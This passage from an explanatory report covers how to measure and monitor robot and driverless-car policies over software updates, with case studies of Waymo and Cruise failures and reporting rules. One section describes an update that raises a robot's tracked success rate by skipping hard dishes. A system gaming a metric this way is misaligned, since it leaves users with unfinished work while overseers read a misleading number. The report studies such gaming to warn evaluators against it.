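| Window | Episodes | Error from outdated episodes | Typical random error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
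| 1 week | 70 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 month | 300 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 months | 600 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1,200 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 1,800 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

A two-month window is about right here. If the failure rate rose only a tenth as fast, the best window would be about eight months. But the operator doesn't know in advance how fast the rate will rise and has to estimate that from the same episodes. Adding robots also helps less when the failure rate is changing. With 100 homes instead of ten, the best window shrinks to about 25 days and the combined error falls by about half, whereas ten times the data would cut it by two thirds if the failure rate were constant.

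### Does evidence survive an update?

A software update changes the policy on a known date, so the operator at least knows which data came from the old version. Results for version 1 support a claim about version 2 only under an assumption about how the two versions differ.

There are good reasons to carry some evidence over from one version of a policy to the next. The arms, sensors and homes are the same, and the developers presumably changed the policy to improve it. Starting from zero after each update would also make some claims impossible to support. In the earlier example, 100 robot arms need 18 months to accumulate 300,000 injury-free hours, so a company that updates every month would never reach that total. Assessors have long used an older system's record to judge its successor, though typically for mechanical and other hardware-only systems, according to Littlewood, Salako and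 colleagues in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, list "proven-in-use" among the concepts that come up in certifying critical systems.

The case for starting evaluation again after retraining is that retraining can alter a neural network's behaviour on any task, including those the developers didn't mean to touch. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large real-robot comparison, gives some indirect evidence of how poorly results transfer. It ranked five VLAs twice, once without task-specific training and once after training on 100 demonstrations per task. On a Franka arm, π0.5 came last without this training and first with it. For the three types of robot in both rankings, the rank correlations were −0.40, −0.20 and 0.20,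 where 1 means the same order. The two rankings used different tasks and different starting versions of each model, so training alone doesn't explain the reversals, and a routine update changes a model much less. Even so, a company would have learned little from the first ranking about how π0.5 would compare after training.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a method for partly reusing evidence from earlier conditions. Its example is a driverless car that has driven safely in winter and will now be driven in summer. An assessor wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. Beforehand, the assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. The method assumes the least favourable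 beliefs that fit these statements. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%.

In this example, 1,000 old scenarios replace only about 120 new ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, and the maximum it can replace depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including the 10% doubt about whether summer is as safe. The car's software stays the same throughout, and the researchers leave updates to future work. Updates are likely to be harder to assess, because weather records can support the claim that summer is no worse, but no comparable evidence exists for a retrained network.

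A failure rate that falls across versions doesn't prove that a policy is safe either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts extrapolated disengagement rates for planning but argues against basing safety decisions on them, because updates and new environments change how often a vehicle fails.

### Many small steps down

A robot can get steadily worse even if every update passes a sensible test. Medical researchers call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies how it could arise in software that learns. Its rule accepts an update that is at most slightly worse on every measure and better on at least one.

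Suppose the dishwasher robot succeeds with 95% of glasses and 95% of pans, and the company tolerates a one-point loss. The first update loses 1 point on glasses and gains 0.1 on pans. The second does the reverse. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after 12 updates that alternate this way, both rates are down to 89.6%.

Comparing every update with the original release prevents this slide, but it lets the company lose almost all its later gains, because a version that has reached 99% can fall back to about 94% and still pass. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules of both kinds. Stricter rules that limited the number of bad approvals over time controlled it while still approving most of the useful updates. However, the simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same, whereas a robot's kitchen changes.

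### Checking a new version in stages

Before release, a company can run a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that earlier versions passed. It is good at catching old faults that return, such as dropping wine glasses, but it cannot detect a fault that no test covers. Shadow running, as noted earlier, does not show what would happen if a new policy controlled the robot.

In a staged release, the company gets real outcomes by installing version 2 on a random tenth of its robots and leaving version 1 on the rest. Both groups work in the same weeks, so winter light affects them equally, and a difference in their failure rates is probably due to the software. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 10% takes about 430 episodes per version. A group of 100 robots that each run one episode a day would complete these in four to five days. A small rise in injuries would still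 go unnoticed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a formal method of this kind for driverless cars, in which safe operation in each stage supports a prediction about a limited period ahead.

### How many trials separate two policies?

To tell a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, developers need

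*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 200 trials per policy

Researchers typically run far fewer trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 30 and describes it as too small for statistically significant comparisons. With 25 trials each, the 80% policy would match or beat the 90% policy about one time in five.

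Sequential tests reduce the number of trials needed when two policies' success rates differ widely. STEP, a test developed by Snyder and colleagues, lets developers check the results after every pair of trials, up to a maximum set in advance. In a towel-folding test, one version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum. Smaller differences take many more trials. When two vision-language-action models put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, the results were not enough to tell which was better, and the team estimates that resolving such a gap would require planning for 500 trials of each.

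A test that can continue forever needs more trials than one with a set maximum. On a simulated task with success rates of 40% and 56%, STEP, which has a maximum, needed 131 trials per policy, while a test without one needed 192. For rates of 0% and 3%, STEP needed 225 and the other test 329. A developer comparing two versions can set a maximum and use the test that needs fewer trials, but an operator monitoring a fleet usually can't, because the operator doesn't know when monitoring will end.

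Partial credit can reduce the number of trials further. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, which starts with a capital of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

new capital = old capital × [1 + *ξ* (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

The scores run from 0 to 1, and *ξ*, also between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier trials. If the capital reaches 20, evaluators can conclude that the new policy is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. Suppose *ξ* = 0.5 and both policies fail to load a plate, but the new one scores 0.75 for getting it to the rack and the old one 0.25 for touching it. The capital grows by 25%, whereas this pair would provide no evidence in a pass-or-fail test. On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential pass-or-fail tests. However,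 it compares average progress, and a policy can make more progress on average without finishing more often.

### Blind comparisons across many sites

A precise comparison in one lab may not hold elsewhere. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and scenes. Each evaluator ran two policies one after the other under closely matched conditions, without knowing which was which, then scored their progress and named the better one. The evaluators made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. As a reference, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 episodes.

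RoboArena's ranking matched the reference better than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because RoboArena and the reference used the same tasks and scenes. But the result is plausible, since 17 tasks can hardly represent everything a general-purpose robot might do.

RoboColosseum extended the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in September and October 2026. It took about 1,123 comparisons for 90% of system pairs to be in the same order as in the final ranking, and 4,755 for 95%. These figures are optimistic, because any growing sample must match the full data in the end. A stricter check split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The halves agreed on about 85% of pairs for two of the robots, but on 59% for the low-cost SO-101 arm, where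 chance would give 50%.

A ranking also doesn't show how often the best policy fails. In RoboColosseum's comparisons without task-specific training, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. After training, π0.5 averaged a 93.6% success rate on five tasks with a two-armed robot and succeeded in all 25 trials on three of them. By the 3/*n* bound, even 25 successes in 25 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%.

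### Can simulation replace real trials?

Simulated trials are easy enough to repeat for every update, but their results need correcting. Badithela and colleagues correct them with prediction-powered inference, described earlier for outcome labels. Here the simulator replaces the judge, and a small number of scenes run both in simulation and on the real robot replace the human-labelled episodes.

The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real results. For one policy, the correlation between paired simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the method saved about 25% of the real trials. For π0 it was 0.59, and the saving was about 20%. Without the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared, even though the robot, policy and simulator were the same. The simulator had captured the difference between hard and easy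 positions but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. A policy update that fixes the hard cases could make a simulator less useful for the same reason.

World models look better at ranking policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used one that put the six policies in nearly the right order, and its estimated success rates correlated almost perfectly with real ones. But those were six different policies, and two versions of one policy may differ by only a couple of points. The model that judges success is another source of error. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the developers of the WorldGym world model checked GPT-4o's verdicts on real recordings, where its balanced accuracy was 0.89, and then used it to judge generated video. On FailBench's wider range of real recordings, GPT-4o scored only 0.69.

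Developers still need real trials, but they can choose them more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) selects camera positions, table heights and object positions within a limit of 100 real trials. This can show where a policy is weak, but the success rate in trials chosen this way doesn't estimate the success rate in customers' homes.

### When developers tune to the test

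A test loses value as developers use it to make decisions. Suppose they train 20 candidate versions that all have a true success rate of 90%, test each one 50 times and release the best. The winner will score about 97% on average by luck, but its success rate in customers' homes will be 90%. Each of the 20 results is correct on its own, and the error comes from choosing the highest. Retesting the winner on new episodes removes this error.

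Developers can also improve a tracked number without improving the robot. Suppose the robot fails with 50 of 1,000 dishes, and 30 of those failures involve the 100 most awkward pans. If an update makes the robot leave those pans on the counter, the family has to load them, but the robot's success rate on the dishes it attempts rises from 95% to 97.8%. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In 2025 they thought this was less likely in robotics because policies were still weak, but that reason applies less as policies improve.

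A test set built from past failures exaggerates a new version's improvement if some of those failures were bad luck. The old version starts with a score of 0% because the developers included only episodes that it failed, but it might pass half of the same tests if it tried again. If so, a new version that passes 60% has improved by 10 points instead of 60. Developers can compare the two versions fairly by running both again.

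A test set built from past failures also becomes a worse guide to the current failure rate as developers fix those failures. Suppose the robot fails in 5% of episodes, and the developers collect and fix the types of failure behind four fifths of these. The new version passes every test in the set but still fails in 1% of episodes, always in ways the set doesn't cover. Adding each new failure to the set keeps old faults from returning, but the set always describes the failures of earlier versions. To estimate how often the current version fails, the operator needs a fresh random sample of its episodes after each update, which brings back the problem of having too few episodes.

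## Who outside the company watches, and what have they found?

Some robot failures become known only because someone outside the company sees them. Regulators receive legally required reports, while police officers, passengers and school districts notice problems by chance. Most of the evidence concerns driverless taxis, which work in public and whose operators must report crashes.

### What companies must report

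The main rules in December 2026 mostly require companies to report harm or danger after it appears.

| Rules | Robots covered | What companies must report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-risk" AI, including some safety functions of machines | Deaths, serious harm, breaches of fundamental-rights law | Within 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for a widespread breach |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines with powered moving parts, including factory robots | Machines that turn out to be dangerous | Immediately |
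| UN rules on automated driving | Vehicles approved under them | Safety-critical events and regular summaries | Soon after serious events, otherwise periodically |
| US crash-reporting order | Driverless cars and advanced driver assistance | Crashes | Within 5 days if serious, monthly for many lesser driverless crashes |
| California's permit rules | Driverless cars on the state's roads | Collisions, among other events | Within 10 days for collisions in testing, under the long-standing rule |

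The AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to look for drift. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, but sets no statistical test or threshold. The Act also covers unequal treatment that breaks fundamental-rights law. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later decisions.

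These duties do not yet bind the maker of an AI-controlled machine. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they were to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reform may also leave AI in machines largely to the Machinery Regulation.

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires some machines to log which versions of their safety software were installed and to keep the log for five years. This would help an investigator after an accident, but nobody has to search the logs for a trend. The draft UN rules, which a working party of regulators approved in January 2026, go further by requiring manufacturers to check whether their safety claims still hold once the vehicles are in use. They do not govern Waymo's cars in California, because the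 United States does not use UN vehicle approvals.

The US order applies only to crashes, so it doesn't require a company to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA. Manufacturers must also report safety defects, but the deadline for filing a recall is counted from when the company itself decides that a defect exists.

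California can act on behaviour that has not caused a crash. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues and can restrict permits for driverless cars. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Neither the US order nor California's rules require an operator to test for drift or to compare how its cars treat different groups of people.

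### The gap for home robots and humanoids

The dishwasher robot may fall outside most of these rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances that other EU product laws cover, and it is unclear whether a humanoid that does housework counts as one of those appliances. The AI Act may not treat a policy that loads plates as high-risk, because it puts AI in a product in that category only if the product needs an outside assessor's approval and the AI either has a safety role or is itself the regulated product.

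General consumer law still applies. In the EU, manufacturers must report accidents in which a consumer product kills or seriously injures someone. In the United States, a company has 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission once it has information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Neither rule requires the company to publish how many hours its robots have worked, so outsiders can't calculate an injury rate. Near misses, such as a robot swinging a knife past a toddler, might never appear in any public record.

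Humanoids in American warehouses come under workplace law. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24, but they may know little about the robot's software. California restricted Waymo's permit to safer tasks, but home robots and humanoids have no general operating permit that a regulator could restrict in the same way.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

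California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The day after that incident, another tried to pass highway-patrol officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. The state's DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Its restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

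The problem had first appeared seven months earlier. Waymo's June recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one car that drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

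Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April and May entries. It began updating the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June, 79 days after the first entry in the filing. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The filing doesn't describe how Waymo tested the update.

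The update did not solve the problem. Citing the November recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November. The last three entries were after the incidents that led to the ban but before it took effect. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

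Press reports differ on how many cars the November recalls cover. The Machine Record mentions a report that gives 3,871, which is the number in the June filing and may have been copied from it. Rivers, citing the November documents, gives 4,488, which is plausible for a growing fleet.

Waymo learned of the spring entries quickly. Its safety committee met the day after the five entries in Phoenix and again the day after the seven in the Bay Area, although the first Phoenix entry was by then nine days old. Outsiders also noticed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars described the experience to reporters. A motorist filmed the attempt to pass the highway patrol.

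All 13 entries in the June filing happened on three dates, as one would expect when many cars run the same software and encounter the same cones. If the first car to enter a closed lane had triggered a fleet-wide alarm that made the others avoid that stretch of road, Waymo might have prevented some of the later entries on the same day.

Waymo could also have tracked the share of closures that its cars entered. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need 3,000 encounters without an entry to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. These would have to be spread over many sites, because several cars often meet the same closure. Injury rates would not have revealed the fault, since none of the reported entries caused a collision.

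Waymo said that there were no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall concerns police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A car in this situation has to remember the officer's last signal. Many VLAs would be at risk of the same error because they use only the current images.

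Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed the recall 13 days later. The company probably learned of the fault soon after the collision, since a collision is hard to miss, but the press accounts do not establish who noticed the fault first or how Waymo verified the fix.

A closed-course test could have revealed this fault before any collision. An actor dressed as an officer would signal the car to stop, a van would pass between them, and testers would record whether the car stayed still. They could repeat this hundreds of times with different vehicles and gestures, which would be much faster than waiting for enough such encounters on public roads.

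### The school buses of Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin during the 2025–26 school year. The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo starts releasing new driving software |
| Mid-September | The software is in broad use |
| 22 September | Video shows a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta |
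| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district counts 19 violations |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes an Austin school bus |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

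The fault shows how an update to one part of a system can change its behaviour elsewhere. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The recall covered 3,067 cars.

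Waymo and outsiders each found evidence of the fault. Waymo's field monitoring picked up a car that passed a stopped school bus on 22 September, which the company later identified as the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about the Atlanta incident, which also happened on 22 September. The agency's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident but rates the likelihood of earlier ones as high, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

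Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The district had footage of Waymo's cars from the first week of classes in August, but nobody there noticed it until the Atlanta incident prompted a review, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The bus drivers had reported nothing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one recording, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

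Waymo traces the fault to software that came into broad use only in mid-September, after the August recordings. At least some of the earliest violations therefore probably had another cause, which fixing this fault would not have addressed.

Waymo might have found the fault sooner by measuring, for each software version, how often its cars moved off before a bus retracted its stop arm. If the new version did this in one encounter in 500, 1,500 encounters would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The August release date may have made this harder, because most schools are closed in July and recent driving data would have included few stopped school buses.

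### Did the violations stop after the fix?

Waymo took 56 days from the first known case to update every affected car, including 18 days after it decided to deploy the fix. The filing mentions "successful validation" before deployment but gives no details of the test.

The first complaints about Waymo's software fix are weak evidence that it failed. Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had made software updates. The district objected that five more violations followed, as School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest violation in the district's count at that point to 14 November, so all five happened while Waymo was still updating its cars.

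Later violations are better evidence, because every car then had the fix. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, while The Independent reported 24. At the pre-fix rate of about 1.5 violations a week, the district would have recorded about ten more in the roughly seven school weeks from 17 November, but it recorded four or five. The update probably helped, but it did not end the violations.

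In one of these later cases, a person made the wrong decision. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the car had stopped correctly and sent the right query.

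Ten months later, NHTSA reported that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's document. If the total includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 incidents must have happened after the fix.

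The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. If NHTSA's count runs to autumn 2026, it covers about three months of school before the fix and eight after. With an unchanged rate and fleet, nearly three quarters of the incidents would come after the fix. If the true share were 55%, the rate would have fallen by more than half, and by even more per car if the fleet grew. NHTSA has not published the numbers needed to check this.

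Waymo disputes that the problem continues, telling reporters that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. When announcing the recall in 2025, the company acknowledged that its "behavior should be better" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The district says Waymo nevertheless refused its request to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times (Quartz, *Waymo has a school bus problem*).

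### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, noticed its most serious failure within hours but did not fully disclose it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's first public statements described the car's braking but not the dragging. The company met California's DMV on 3 October. According to the DMV, Cruise showed video only up to the first stop, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

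Cruise replied that it had shown regulators the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings but had internet problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. It blamed poor leadership and judgement but did not find that staff had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over those reports, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

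The car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its software was designed to pull over after one. A test with a dummy under the car could have revealed the danger before anyone was hurt. About five weeks after the crash, Cruise filed a recall for 950 cars, with an update that would make a car stay still after a Crash like this one. Cruise never verified the fix in driverless service, because it had already suspended that service and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

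### Faults that nobody outside hears about

Public cases are a biased sample of what monitoring finds. If a company catches a fault in testing, or after one harmless event, it can often fix the fault without telling anyone. The faults that become public are mostly those that caused harm, lasted long enough for outsiders to see, or led to a recall.

Suppose one company has 100 faults and catches 95 of them privately, while another has ten and catches five. Outsiders see five faults at each company, so they can't tell that the first catches 95% of its faults and the second 50%, or that the first has ten times as many. The Waymo cases therefore show that serious faults can get past a large monitoring programme, but not how often they do. Waymo's recall filings describe some of what its own monitoring found, but these findings are self-reported.

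Two independent sets of records would allow an estimate of the total number of violations. Suppose a school district's cameras record 20 violations and the company's own monitoring had flagged 15 of them. The company then detects about 15/20 = 75% of violations. If its log contains 30 violations from the same buses and period, the true total is about 30/0.75 = 40. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the cameras and the company's monitor miss violations independently. If both tend to miss the same ones, for example in heavy rain, the estimated detection rate will be too high.

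NHTSA can demand a company's records and compare them with a school district's. There is usually no second set of records for a robot in a private kitchen. The family may see a broken glass in the evening, but only the company's cameras will have recorded how it broke.
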